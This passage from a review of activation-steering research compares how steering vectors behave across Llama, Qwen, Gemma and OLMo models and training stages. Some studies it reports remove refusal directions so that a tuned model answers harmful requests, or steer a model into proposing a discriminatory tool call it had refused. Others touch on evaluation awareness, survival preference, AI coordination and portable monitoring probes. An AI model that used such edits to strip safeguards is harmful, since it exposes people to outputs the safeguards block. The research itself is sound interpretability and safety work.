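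*CorrSteer* (2025) steers with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits the residual stream into many separate directions. It sets each feature's coefficient to the feature's average activation when the model succeeds at the task. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measured the smallest coefficient that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 points. The median was 3 in Gemma-2-2B and 5 in Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller difference than the one between features at a single layer of Gemma-2-2B, which needed anything from 2 to 10. At that layer, 12 of 100 features never reached the target at the strengths tested.

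Relative strength is still useful for predicting damage. In Raj's tests on Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5, it had a rank correlation of 0.82 with lost accuracy in predicting ordinary text and 0.57 with lost accuracy on GSM8K.

### Choosing settings on the test data

Researchers search for the best steering strength and layer, and this search can produce false gains. Suppose steering does nothing, and a model answers half of 200 test questions correctly. Its score will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If a researcher tries 20 independent settings and reports the best one, the reported gain will average nearly 7 points. On new questions, or on another model with the same setting, this gain will disappear, and the method will seem not to transfer even though it never worked. Neighboring layers and strengths give similar results, so the inflation is usually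 smaller, but it grows with the number of settings and shrinks with the number of questions.

This kind of selection is common. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tested Gemma-2-27B at two layers and kept the one where resistance appeared more often. The paper acknowledges that choosing layers after seeing the results could introduce bias. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) discloses a related problem. It chose the layers using one method's vectors, which slightly favors that method in later comparisons.

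The remedy is to choose the layer and strength on one set of questions and report results on another. Raj did this, and the average gain hardly changed. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) also chose layers and strengths on separate questions. It took its vectors from the last token of the prompt instead of an average over the answer, which raised steering success by 20 percentage points on Llama, 29 on Qwen and 28 on Gemma. These gains are too large to have come from the search over layers and strengths.

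Inflation is worse when there are far more options. When Wu and colleagues picked the individual neurons that responded most selectively to a concept, those neurons had a selectivity score of about 6 on the data used to pick them and about 2 on new data. Some scored no better than neurons picked for made-up concepts.

### What remains after a careful search

Whether steering works can depend on the layer where it is applied. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, *TopoSteer* (2026) reports that steering helped at layer 15, did almost nothing at early layers, and lowered performance at some others. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) tested every layer of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and found that the layer with the highest score on a measure computed without any steering was usually a good choice. In the paper's best setup, that layer gave a median of 89% of the improvement available at the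 best layer. But for one behavior, a preference for the model's own survival, Qwen barely responded to steering at any layer.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, compared models on a common scale of relative strength, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They scored how strongly the text expressed the target emotion or trait from 0 to 100, and counted only strengths that kept it fluent and on task. These are the results for CAA:

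| Model | Emotions | Personality traits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.5 → 58.6 | 66.9 → 75.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.7 → 61.9 | 67.7 → 77.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23.2 → 78.9 | 60.7 → 77.2 |

Llama and Qwen gained almost the same amount, and Gemma gained more. On personality traits, Gemma gained more partly because it started lower. The team picked the highest-scoring strength without testing it on separate prompts, so the gains are probably somewhat too high, but it tried the same number of strengths on all three models. CAA can therefore look much more consistent across models when each gets a suitable strength than when settings are copied between them.

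Unequal doses can't explain all the failures, though. Many function vectors still worked poorly after Da Silva and colleagues searched for settings on each model. That search covered a 128-fold range of strengths, far wider than the 2.25-fold difference in dose among the Qwen3 models. Task vectors, which have no strength setting, often failed too.

A few of these failures may still be due to settings the team didn't try. But a better steering strength can't fix a vector that represents the wrong behavior, such as a sycophancy direction that overfits its example questions.

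## Tests of how models represent the same behavior

Steering assumes that a behavior corresponds to one direction in the residual stream, that this direction is much the same for every input, and that later layers use it to produce the behavior. If these assumptions all hold in one model but not in another, the same procedure will produce a useful vector only in the first, whatever layer and strength the experimenter picks.

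### Agreement among the examples

CAA can compute an average difference even when the individual differences have little in common. Suppose two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their mean is (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The differences (3, 9) and (3, −9) have the same mean, but each has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with it. CAA therefore produces the same steering vector in both cases, although in the second it is a poor match for either difference.

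*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) measured this agreement in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about a different behavior. Steering had a larger average effect and moved fewer inputs in the wrong direction on datasets where the differences agreed more closely.

They also measured how well the steering direction separates examples that show the behavior from examples that do not. If $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the two groups' average positions along the direction, and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are their spreads, the separation is

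$$d' = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)/2}}.$$

The two groups hardly overlapped for the behaviors that were easiest to steer and overlapped heavily for the hardest. The two measures are correlated, so they are not independent confirmations.

A developer could compute both measures on a new model before steering it. But the study covers only one model, Llama 2, so it explains only why some behaviors are easier to steer than others in that model. Explaining poor transfer would require showing that the examples of one behavior agree in a model where steering works and disagree in a model where it fails.

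Another result from the same study fits the idea of a single direction less well. The team built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some with added instructions or worked examples. Vectors built from the same questions but different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, almost perpendicular. Yet they worked about equally well on average and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer thesis on the same experiments, Braun (2025) concludes that adding one fixed vector is too simple for behaviors that the model represents non-linearly. That is plausible, but badly written example questions would also produce scattered differences and weak steering.

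### A sycophancy direction that failed on new questions

In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction behind one form of sycophancy, dropping a correct answer when the user objects. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, then objected using one of four wordings. The models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 42% and 43% of cases, but the most effective wording differed between them.

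The researchers recorded the residual stream just before the model's second answer. For each question, they subtracted the average activation when the model kept its answer from the average when it gave in, then averaged these differences across all questions. They compared cases within each question to cancel out the effect of its topic.

They scored the resulting direction by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case of giving in lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen case of holding firm. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.81 in a pilot with 52 cases from Qwen and 0.71 in the full Llama sample. They computed both scores on the same cases they had used to find the direction.

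Such scores are too high because each case is scored using averages that include it. For example, suppose four activations have length one and are all perpendicular to each other, and two of them are labeled "gave in" at random. The difference between the group averages is (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) in terms of the four activations. The two labeled "gave in" score +0.5 and the other two score −0.5, so the separation is perfect whichever two were labeled. A fifth activation, perpendicular to the other four, scores zero. Real activations are not perfectly perpendicular, but Qwen's have 1,536 entries and the pilot had only 52 cases, so this kind of overfitting could easily occur.

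To fix this, the researchers left out one question at a time, computed the direction from the others, and scored only the cases from the question left out. They also repeated this 20 times with the labels shuffled within each question, to see what scores meaningless labels produce. Before running the test, they set 0.70 as the lowest score they would call usable.

| AUROC | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
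|---|---|---|
| Same cases, pilot | 0.81 | not run |
| Same cases, full sample | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Held-out questions | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Shuffled labels, mean plus two standard deviations | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Control direction, held-out questions | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The control direction separated prompts that contained an objection from prompts that did not. Its perfect score shows that the procedure can find a direction, but this one was easy to find because the texts differ. A control of intermediate difficulty would give better evidence of whether the test could have detected a subtle direction.

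The matching also made the task harder. Because both models used greedy decoding, the four cases for each question differed only in the wording of the user's objection. But a version without the matching did little better, with held-out scores of 0.56 for Qwen and 0.58 for Llama.

Aamir and Bin Adil had planned to intervene on the direction only if it passed the 0.70 threshold. It didn't, so they ran no steering experiments, and whether sycophancy can be steered in these models remains open. But their result shows how a direction can look equally convincing in two model families and be mostly an artifact in both. There is no reason to expect such a direction to work on a third model, or even on another question.

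### Steering a few attention heads

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, had more success against the same kind of sycophancy in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained linear probes on the residual stream, the MLP outputs or single attention heads to tell sycophantic from non-sycophantic dialogues, then steered the models along the directions the probes learned. The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that the models changed to wrong ones after the user objected.

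| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2 | 44.2 |
| MLP, probe direction | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Attention heads, probe direction | 34.4 | 25.0 |

Steering the heads halved the rate in Llama, but the gain in Gemma is much less certain. The published percentages match a test set of 164 questions, so Gemma would have improved from about 35 lost answers out of 86 to 31 out of 90. On MMLU questions, the rate fell by 8 points in Gemma and 5 in Llama, but instructing Llama to stay truthful worked as well there as steering it.

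The residual-stream probe reached 99.6% accuracy in Gemma, but steering along its direction had no useful effect. That accuracy also seems hard to reconcile with Aamir and Bin Adil's score of 0.58 or less. The results probably differ because Genadi and colleagues' labeled dialogues include the model's second answer, so a probe can succeed by recognizing that the model has already given in. Aamir and Bin Adil tried to predict the reply before it began. The two studies' models also differed in size by a factor of two to three.

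A direction that predicts a behavior may reflect a consequence of the behavior. If so, steering along it will not change the cause. In Gemma, the attention heads that best predicted sycophancy attended mainly to the user's objection and the model's own apology. Steering these heads may weaken the influence of those words on the answer.

In Llama, a fixed matrix carries the heads' outputs into the residual stream, so adding a constant to some heads is the same as adding a particular vector to the residual stream at each of those layers. Since head steering worked in Llama, an effective residual-stream intervention also exists, but the residual-stream probe did not find it. The signal was concentrated in fewer heads in Llama than in Gemma, which may be why head steering worked better in Llama, though two models are too few to tell.

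### Steering toward a meaning or toward a letter

A vector can pass a test on new questions and still represent the wrong thing, such as an answer's letter instead of its meaning. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) computed CAA vectors from questions about whether an action in a given situation is taboo (always option A), normal (B) or expected (C). They then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. If A now means expected and C means normal, a vector that represents "expected" should favor A, while a vector that represents the letter should still favor C.

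Averaged over four models, the vectors shifted the log-likelihood margin by 4.63 under the original lettering. After one reassignment of the letters, the shift toward the old letter was 3.00 and the shift toward the intended meaning was −0.33. A larger test also changed the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the effect followed the option's label more than its meaning. In Qwen2.5-7B, it followed the meaning more. Testing only the original lettering could not have revealed this difference, because there the letter and the meaning always identify the same option.

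On a test of logical relations between sentences, the effect again followed the meaning in Qwen, but it followed the letter in the other three models. On a set of moral judgments, it followed the meaning in the combined results, so the effect depends on the task as well as the model. It also depends on how the vectors are computed. Unlike Panickssery and colleagues, Gao and colleagues did not balance the letters when computing theirs. When they recorded activations at the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, the letter effect fell by 98%.

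In tests on Llama 2 Chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the published CAA refusal vector made the models much more likely to choose the refusing option in multiple-choice questions but did not increase refusals in free writing. The published sycophancy vector increased sycophancy in free writing without raising the multiple-choice score.

### Other vectors of the same size

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested whether a function vector puts the model into the state it would normally reach when doing the task. They used a Qwen model for putting verbs into the past tense and a Llama model for translating English into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten examples with shuffled answers, so the examples no longer showed the task. Adding the function vector should then restore the task.

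The score is the average gain, over 64 prompts, in the right answer's log probability relative to an alternative's. A score of 1 equals the gain from copying in activations from a correct prompt at the tested layer and every later one.

| Change made at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at its tuned strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Function vector shrunk to the natural difference | 0.01 | 0.02 |
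| Activation copied from the correct prompt | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Three other task-related directions, same length as the function vector | 0.61 to 0.67 | 0.09 or less |
| Random direction, same length | 0.18 | 0.09 or less |

The natural difference is the distance between the model's activations on the correct and shuffled prompts. The vectors that changed the answer were 77 times as long as this distance in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At the natural length, both the vectors and the model's own activation from the correct prompt had almost no effect. The longer vectors therefore did not change the answer by recreating the model's usual state at that layer.

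In Llama, no other direction tested at the same length worked nearly as well as the function vector, so the effect was specific to that vector. In Qwen, three other directions worked better. Two came from the difference between correct and shuffled prompts for the same task, so their success is not very surprising. The third was the function vector for a different task, which should not have produced past tenses better than the vector built for them. Adding any of several large, structured vectors may weaken the wrong answer suggested by the shuffled examples, which would raise the score without giving the model information about the task.

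Hossain and colleagues' date vectors were more specific in Qwen than in Llama, so interventions are not always more specific in Llama. Shih and colleagues used a different task, layer and strength for each model. Specificity seems to depend on the combination of model, task, layer and strength, so researchers have to measure it for each combination.

Two models can improve by the same amount for unrelated reasons. One model's steering vector may represent the behavior, while the other's favors a particular multiple-choice letter or is large enough to disrupt the wrong answer. Gains in both Qwen and Llama therefore may not come from the same effect, and they may change differently with a new answer format or a related task.

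Shih and colleagues also built a case where a model clearly does use the edited value. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve puzzles by writing down the current state after each move. They then edited the model's internal representation of one part of that state without changing the written text. In two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match. A Mistral model reached 93% and 94%. The same representation thus worked in two model families, but both models had received special training to write down the state.

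### Moving vectors between families

If models represent a behavior in similar ways, a steering vector should be translatable from one to another. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, tried this with the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map $T$ from the source model's activations to the target model's and used it to translate the steering vector.

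In the main test, the moved vectors worked about as well as the target model's own. But the team had fitted $T$ on the same texts that produced the steering vector, which nearly guarantees success. Let the rows of $A_s$ and $A_t$ be the two models' activations on those texts. When there are fewer texts than entries in an activation, a perfect fit usually exists, so that $A_s T = A_t$. A CAA vector is a weighted sum of the rows, $v_s = wA_s$, with positive weights for examples that show the behavior and negative weights for the rest. It follows that

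$$v_s T = wA_sT = wA_t = v_t.$$

The moved vector is then just the target model's own vector, whether or not the models share anything.

In its stricter test, the team fitted $T$ on texts about an unrelated concept. The table shows results for two of the behaviors tested, as percentages. The figures for willingness to coordinate with other AIs are the average probability of the matching answer, and those for harmfulness are the share of harmful answers.

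| Behavior and target model | No steering | Own vector | Moved vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination, Llama 2 | 30 | 75 | 79 from Qwen2, 80 from Llama 3.1 |
| AI coordination, Qwen2 | 9 | 11 | 12 from Llama 2, 13 from Llama 3.1 |
| AI coordination, Llama 3.1 | 20 | 32 | 29 from Llama 2, 34 from Qwen2 |
| Harmfulness, Llama 2 | 0 | 96 | 94 from Qwen2, 36 from Llama 3.1 |
| Harmfulness, Qwen2 | 0 | 88 | 42 from Llama 2, 32 from Llama 3.1 |
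| Harmfulness, Llama 3.1 | 4 | 100 | 38 from Llama 2, 64 from Qwen2 |

For harmfulness, every transferred vector had some effect, but most were much weaker in the target model than in the model they came from. For AI coordination, the size of the effect depended almost entirely on the target model. Qwen2's vector had little effect on Qwen2 but raised Llama 2's score from 30% to 79%. Llama 2's vector had a strong effect on Llama 2 and almost none on Qwen2.

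Some of that contrast may come from the settings and how the behavior was measured. The team used a multiplier of 1 for every behavior in the multiple-choice tests, which may have been too weak for Qwen2. In free writing, each model's own vector raised the coordination score slightly more in Qwen2 (1.1 points on a 10-point scale) than in Llama 2 (0.6 points).

Copying a vector from one model to another without a map between their activation spaces failed. Llama 2 has the same width as Llama 3.1, but Llama 3.1's corrigibility vector lowered the probability of the corrigible answer in Llama 2 from 64% to 56%, while Llama 2's own vector raised it to 91%.

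### Words and safety directions

The most extensive cross-family test is Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. They used 17 base models from the Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, which gave 56 pairs when each pair has a source and a target. Instead of collecting examples of a behavior, they computed a vector for each word $t$:

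$$v_t = J^\top u_t.$$

Here $u_t$ is the word's row in the vocabulary head, and the matrix $J$ gives the average effect of a small change at the chosen layer on the final layer. The vector is the direction that most increases the word's score.

For each pair of models, the researchers fitted a rotation from one model's word vectors to the other's on 6,000 words, then tested it on 300 other words. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it can succeed only if the models arrange words in nearly the same shape. The test measured each vector's side effects on other words. A vector for "dog" should raise the score of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor", and a rotated vector should raise these scores in the same proportions as the target model's own "dog" vector.

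Across 2,499 other words, the effects of the rotated vector and the model's own vector had a rank correlation of 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in the late layers. An unrestricted linear map raised these correlations to 0.85 and 0.78, while rotations fitted to mismatched words gave correlations of zero or below. Rotated vectors from four language models, three of them trained only on text, also changed how Qwen3-VL-2B described the contents of a photograph in 87% of tests, for example from a dog to an elephant.

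This is good evidence that model families share much of their geometry for words. It is weaker evidence about sycophancy or refusal, because the test defines a direction for every word, but a behavior may not have one.

In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) moved a direction that tracked how often a model proposes harmful actions with software tools. They moved it only to larger models in the same family: from Qwen3.5-9B to 27B, from Ministral-3-8B to 14B, and from Llama-3.1-8B to 70B. They fitted the map only on harmless requests, so the algebraic shortcut in Huang and colleagues' main test does not arise. They report that the direction transferred. In one example, Ministral-3-14B had refused to screen out job applicants from public schools and poor neighborhoods, but with the moved direction added, it proposed a tool call to do so.

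The layer and strength of the intervention did not transfer with the direction, so the team chose them separately for each larger model. In Llama, the chosen layer went from 26 of 32 in the smaller model to 78 of 80 in the larger one. The choice of layer for the smaller Qwen model was weakly supported, since its validation data included only two unsafe responses.

### Moving probes instead of vectors

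Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved probes between models without fitting any map. They described each input by its angles to a shared list of example texts, called anchors:

$$r(x) = \big[\angle(h(x), h(a_1)),\ \ldots,\ \angle(h(x), h(a_k))\big].$$

In this version, $h$ joins the activations from all layers into one vector. The descriptions have the same length for models of different sizes, so a probe trained on one model can run on another. The team tested models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families on trivia, safety monitoring and mathematics. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their above-chance score. In mathematics, for instance, the AUROC for predicting whether a solution would be correct fell from 0.82 to 0.78.

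On GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model outside the original group, the transferred mathematics probes scored 0.52, although a probe trained on that model reached about 0.79. On TruthfulQA, every probe transferred to Llama-3.2-3B scored near chance, while a probe trained on that model worked well. In both cases, the target model contained the information but arranged it differently from the source models.

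### Whether shared geometry conflicts with unreliable steering

Steering can be unreliable even when models partly share geometry, because a map between models can transfer a bad vector as accurately as a good one. In Huang and colleagues' tests, each model's own sycophancy vector raised the probability of the sycophantic answer by no more than 2 points, and vectors transferred with an unrelated map raised it by no more than about 4. Tan and colleagues found that behaviors rank similarly by steerability across models, which would be expected if model families represent the same behaviors well and the same ones badly.

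Models also share representations only partly, so the same intended change can have different side effects in each model. When Murphy and Brostow steered two models toward the same word, each with its own vector, the side effects on other words had a rank correlation of only about 0.45. Because a probe only reads activations, successful probe transfer shows that models organize information similarly, but not that they will respond similarly to steering.

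These results weaken one explanation of poor transfer, that model families represent the same things in unrelated ways. A more direct test would take a behavior that steers well in one model and badly in another, move the good vector across with a map fitted on other texts, and retune its strength in the target model. If the moved vector worked, the target model's own examples had produced a poor vector. If it failed, either the map had lost the behavior or the target model's later layers do not use that direction. Huang and colleagues' AI-coordination results come closest to this test. They suggest that the obstacle was in Qwen2 and not in the vector, but the study included no search over strengths, so the strength used may have been too low.

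## Comparisons of training stages and recipes

The target model seemed to be the obstacle when Qwen2 barely responded to vectors that worked on Llama 2. If so, comparing finished families such as Llama and Qwen can't show which part of the model's development is responsible, because the families differ at once in training text, design, post-training and sometimes distillation, in which a smaller model trains on a larger one's output probabilities.

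Comparing checkpoints of a single model isolates the effect of a training stage better than comparing different models. Pretraining produces a base model, which supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains on example answers. Preference tuning, often with DPO, trains the model to favor the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) rewards answers that pass a check or score well. Checkpoints saved between these stages share an architecture, a tokenizer and a pretraining run, so apart from noise, any difference in how they respond to steering must come from the training in between.

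Few developers publish such checkpoints. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) names OLMo (an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI), Instella and Llama 3.1 variants as exceptions.

### Pretraining, architecture and distillation

Da Silva and colleagues used OLMo to test one explanation for DoLa's failures. Many recent models go through a second stage of pretraining on higher-quality text at a much lower learning rate. They suspected that this stage makes answers' probabilities rise late and suddenly, which would leave DoLa little to contrast. But they found no significant difference between OLMo at the end of the first stage and at the end of the second, and the late rise was already present after 100 billion tokens, early in the first stage.

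This is evidence against the second stage being the cause, at least in OLMo. However, the team compared the probabilities at each layer rather than DoLa's gains at each checkpoint, and they say that results from one model are not conclusive.

They also compared attention types, activation functions and context lengths, and found no pattern by architecture. The 14 families differ in all these ways at once, so only a strong effect would have stood out, and architecture may still have a weaker influence.

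Gemma 2 9B was the only outlier. Its top token had a probability of nearly 1.0 even in early layers, and the team points out that Google trained the model by distillation. Distillation may explain the difference, but Gemma 2 differs from the other families in other ways too. Google trained the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 without distillation, and function vectors performed especially badly on that model.

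Post-training helped function vectors but tended to hurt task vectors. The gains were largest where the base model had done poorly and where the vector combined many attention heads. Da Silva and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning spreads information across more heads. That would explain the gain for function vectors, but it doesn't obviously explain the loss for task vectors.

Part of the difference could come from scoring vectors by the share of five-shot accuracy they recover. For example, if a vector gives 56% accuracy both before and after post-training, but five-shot accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, the recovered share rises from 70% to 80% although the vector works no better. Even so, the opposite results make it hard to call a post-trained model more or less steerable without naming the method.

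### Honesty steering at seven stages of OLMo 3

The most detailed comparison of stages is in *AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026), which steered seven 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 checkpoints toward and away from honesty. One training branch, Instruct, produces a chat model and includes explicit safety data. The other, Think, produces a model that reasons at length before answering, and its RL rewards correct answers.

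Clark used a single method, which is more elaborate than adding a vector. It trains a small adapter that rotates and rescales parts of the matrices that write to the residual stream. Setting the adapter to +1 or −1 pushes the model in opposite directions, and setting it to 0 restores the original model. Because the adapter needs training and changes the matrices while it is on, it is only loosely an inference-time intervention. Clark trained it on 800 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, "honest" or "dishonest", and tested it on 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas with yes-or-no answers.

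The score, Steering F1, rewards changed answers on questions about honesty and penalizes changes elsewhere. Let $n$ be the number of answers that flip the intended way minus the number that flip the wrong way, or zero if that is negative. Let $a$ be the number of flips on control questions, such as a choice of favorite color, and $N$ the number of honesty questions. Then

$$P = \frac{n}{n+a}, \qquad R = \frac{n}{N}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

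If an intervention produces 20 intended flips and 5 wrong ones on 100 honesty questions, plus 10 flips on control questions, then $n$ is 15, $P$ is 0.6 and $R$ is 0.15. The score is 0.24, or 24 on Clark's scale. Clark also weights each flip by how confident the model was beforehand and lowers the score if the effect is weak in either direction.

| Checkpoint | Score | Honesty answers flipped as intended | Control answers flipped | Score from prompting |
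|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.0 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 1.8 | 5.3% | 24.1% | 10.8 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 0.6 | 3.3% | 9.5% | 0.0 |
| Instruct, final | 0.3 | 2.5% | 20.6% | 0.0 |
| Think, after SFT | 4.2 | 9.6% | 12.3% | 0.0 |
| Think, after DPO | 1.2 | 3.6% | 9.2% | 0.0 |
| Think, final | 6.4 | 14.5% | 22.5% | 0.0 |

The score fell steadily through the Instruct branch. In the Think branch, it fell after preference tuning but ended higher than it began. Clark suggests that safety training adds filters near the output that block persona changes, while reasoning training keeps the internal structure flexible.

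All seven OLMo scores are low compared with the 31.2 that the same method scored on Gemma-3-1B. On Gemma, the typical spread between training runs with different random seeds was 5 to 7 points, which is as large as the whole range of the OLMo scores. The spread was smaller for weaker variants of the method, which had scores such as 1.8 ± 1.7 and 5.2 ± 3.8, so the gap between 0.3 and 6.4 on OLMo may well be real. The drops from 1.8 to 0.6 to 0.3 are too small to trust. If the spread were 5 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference would require about 11 runs per checkpoint.

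The adapter's default settings also worked reliably only up to 4 billion parameters. On larger models, most random starting points failed, so a low OLMo score may reflect an unlucky run. Results from the checkpoint after Instruct SFT support this explanation. A plain prompt scored 10.8 there and the adapter scored 1.8, so the model's answers could be changed at that stage even though the adapter failed to do so.

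At every checkpoint, the adapter flipped a larger share of the control answers than of the honesty answers. A higher score in this table may therefore partly reflect how easily a model's answers change in general.

The Think and Instruct branches aren't independent. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) explains that Instruct SFT starts from the Think SFT checkpoint. The scores along the Instruct line are therefore 4.2, 1.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the line includes an extra round of training on about 2.2 million examples that removes reasoning traces and adds function calling. The decline could come from safety data, from losing the reasoning format, or from more training. Scores also fell after preference tuning in both branches, which doesn't fit an explanation based only on safety.

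At most, the results suggest that post-training can change how one adapter works on one 7-billion-parameter model. They can't show that the same process explains a difference between Llama and Qwen.

### A steering vector on the same model family

In a second comparison, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) computed a standard steering vector from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt was set in ordinary use and the other in a test. The researchers added the vector, with its strength set in relative terms, to OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters at four training stages (Base, SFT, DPO and Think). A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how clearly it showed awareness of being tested.

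In the 7-billion-parameter model, the largest effect grew at each stage and reached about 0.7 points in Think. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it peaked in Base, was smaller after SFT and DPO, and rose to about 0.2 in Think. Only the smaller model matches the paper's abstract, which describes the effect as growing at every stage.

These results conflict with Clark's in two ways. Base models responded to the vector but not to the adapter, and preference tuning did not reduce the vector's effect in the 7-billion-parameter model. Clark suggests that the base model may have scored zero because the forced yes-or-no format requires following instructions, which it can't do. Heidari and colleagues let the model write freely instead.

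Their comparison is also uneven. They scored layers across nearly the full depth of the smaller model but only layers 22 to 40 of the larger one, so they may have missed its best layer. Think also writes out its reasoning, while Base answers directly, so Think has more opportunity to mention a test. For the smaller Think model, the appendix lists strengths up to 2.4, compared with 1.0 for the other stages, although the main text gives a maximum of 1.0 for all stages.

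The directions from SFT, DPO and Think were almost identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998. Base's direction was less similar to these, at 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger. The effect kept changing after SFT even though the direction barely did, so the cause must be how the model responds to the vector, the size of the dose or the measurement.

### Two recipes on one Llama base

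Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, came closer to comparing recipes. They copied vectors directly between three models: the Llama-3.1-8B base model, Meta's Instruct version of it, and a version post-trained only with SFT on the public Tülu 3 data set.

A truthfulness direction from the base model transferred almost perfectly to Instruct. Scores measure how fully a vector flipped Instruct's verdict on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", with 1 meaning a complete flip. On statements about cities, Instruct's own vector scored 0.88 and the base model's vector scored 0.90. Across six sets of statements, the base vector never scored more than 0.03 below Instruct's own.

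Refusal was different. The team removed a refusal direction when testing 100 harmful requests and added one when testing 100 harmless requests. The table gives the percentage of answers that began with a refusal phrase.

| Model | Requests | No steering | Own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | harmful, direction removed | 21 | 17 | same |
| Tülu SFT | harmful, direction removed | 99 | 79 | 99 |
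| Instruct | harmful, direction removed | 98 | 1 | 95 |
| Base | harmless, direction added | 1 | 59 | same |
| Tülu SFT | harmless, direction added | 1 | 100 | 85 |
| Instruct | harmless, direction added | 0 | 100 | 8 |

Adding the base model's direction made the Tülu model refuse 85% of harmless requests but made Instruct refuse only 8%. When each model's own direction was removed, Instruct stopped refusing almost entirely, while the Tülu model still made most of its refusals. The two models have the same architecture, tokenizer and pretraining, so post-training must account for these differences, either directly or by changing which intervention settings are suitable. This is the best evidence here that a post-training recipe can determine whether an intervention works.

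The comparison doesn't identify which part of the recipe is responsible, because Instruct was trained in more stages and on different data. The team also chose the most effective layer and token position for each direction but didn't tune the intervention strength for each model. Counting refusal phrases may miss refusals that a base model words differently.

Truthfulness and refusal vectors may transfer differently because pretraining text contains many true and false statements, while models learn to refuse requests largely in post-training. If so, vectors for behaviors learned in pretraining should transfer better across training recipes than vectors for behaviors learned later. Du and colleagues found the same pattern for truthfulness in Mistral-7B-v0.3 and for refusal in Qwen-1.5-0.5B and Gemma-2-9B, but two behaviors are too few to establish a general rule.

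### Tool use and reasoning

Post-training can also connect an existing direction more closely to the output. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) steered models' choice of software tool. At the last layer used for steering, the vectors from instruction-tuned models pointed toward the chosen tool's token 1.5 to 1.9 times as strongly as those from base models. Steering didn't work on a 270-million-parameter base model even though it had more internal features specific to particular tools than its tuned version, so having a representation of a tool was evidently not enough for steering to work.

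*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) argues that training for reasoning reuses representations from the base model. It studies how a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 backtracks, or abandons one line of thought for another. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors to improve mathematical reasoning and traced how they work when added just before the last layer. In Qwen, the gain depended mainly on what the attention heads copied forward, while in Llama no single head or matrix explained it. If a training recipe changes only one of these mechanisms, the same kind of vector could stop working in one family but not the other.

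### Qwen and Llama give in to different objections

Aamir and Bin Adil, whose search for a sycophancy direction failed, did find a clear difference in how their two models responded to the four objections. These are the percentages of initially correct trivia answers that became wrong:

| Objection | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 49.7 | 37.8 |
| Everyone else disagrees | 42.1 | 45.1 |
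| An expert disagrees | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| The answer upsets the user | 37.7 | 52.4 |

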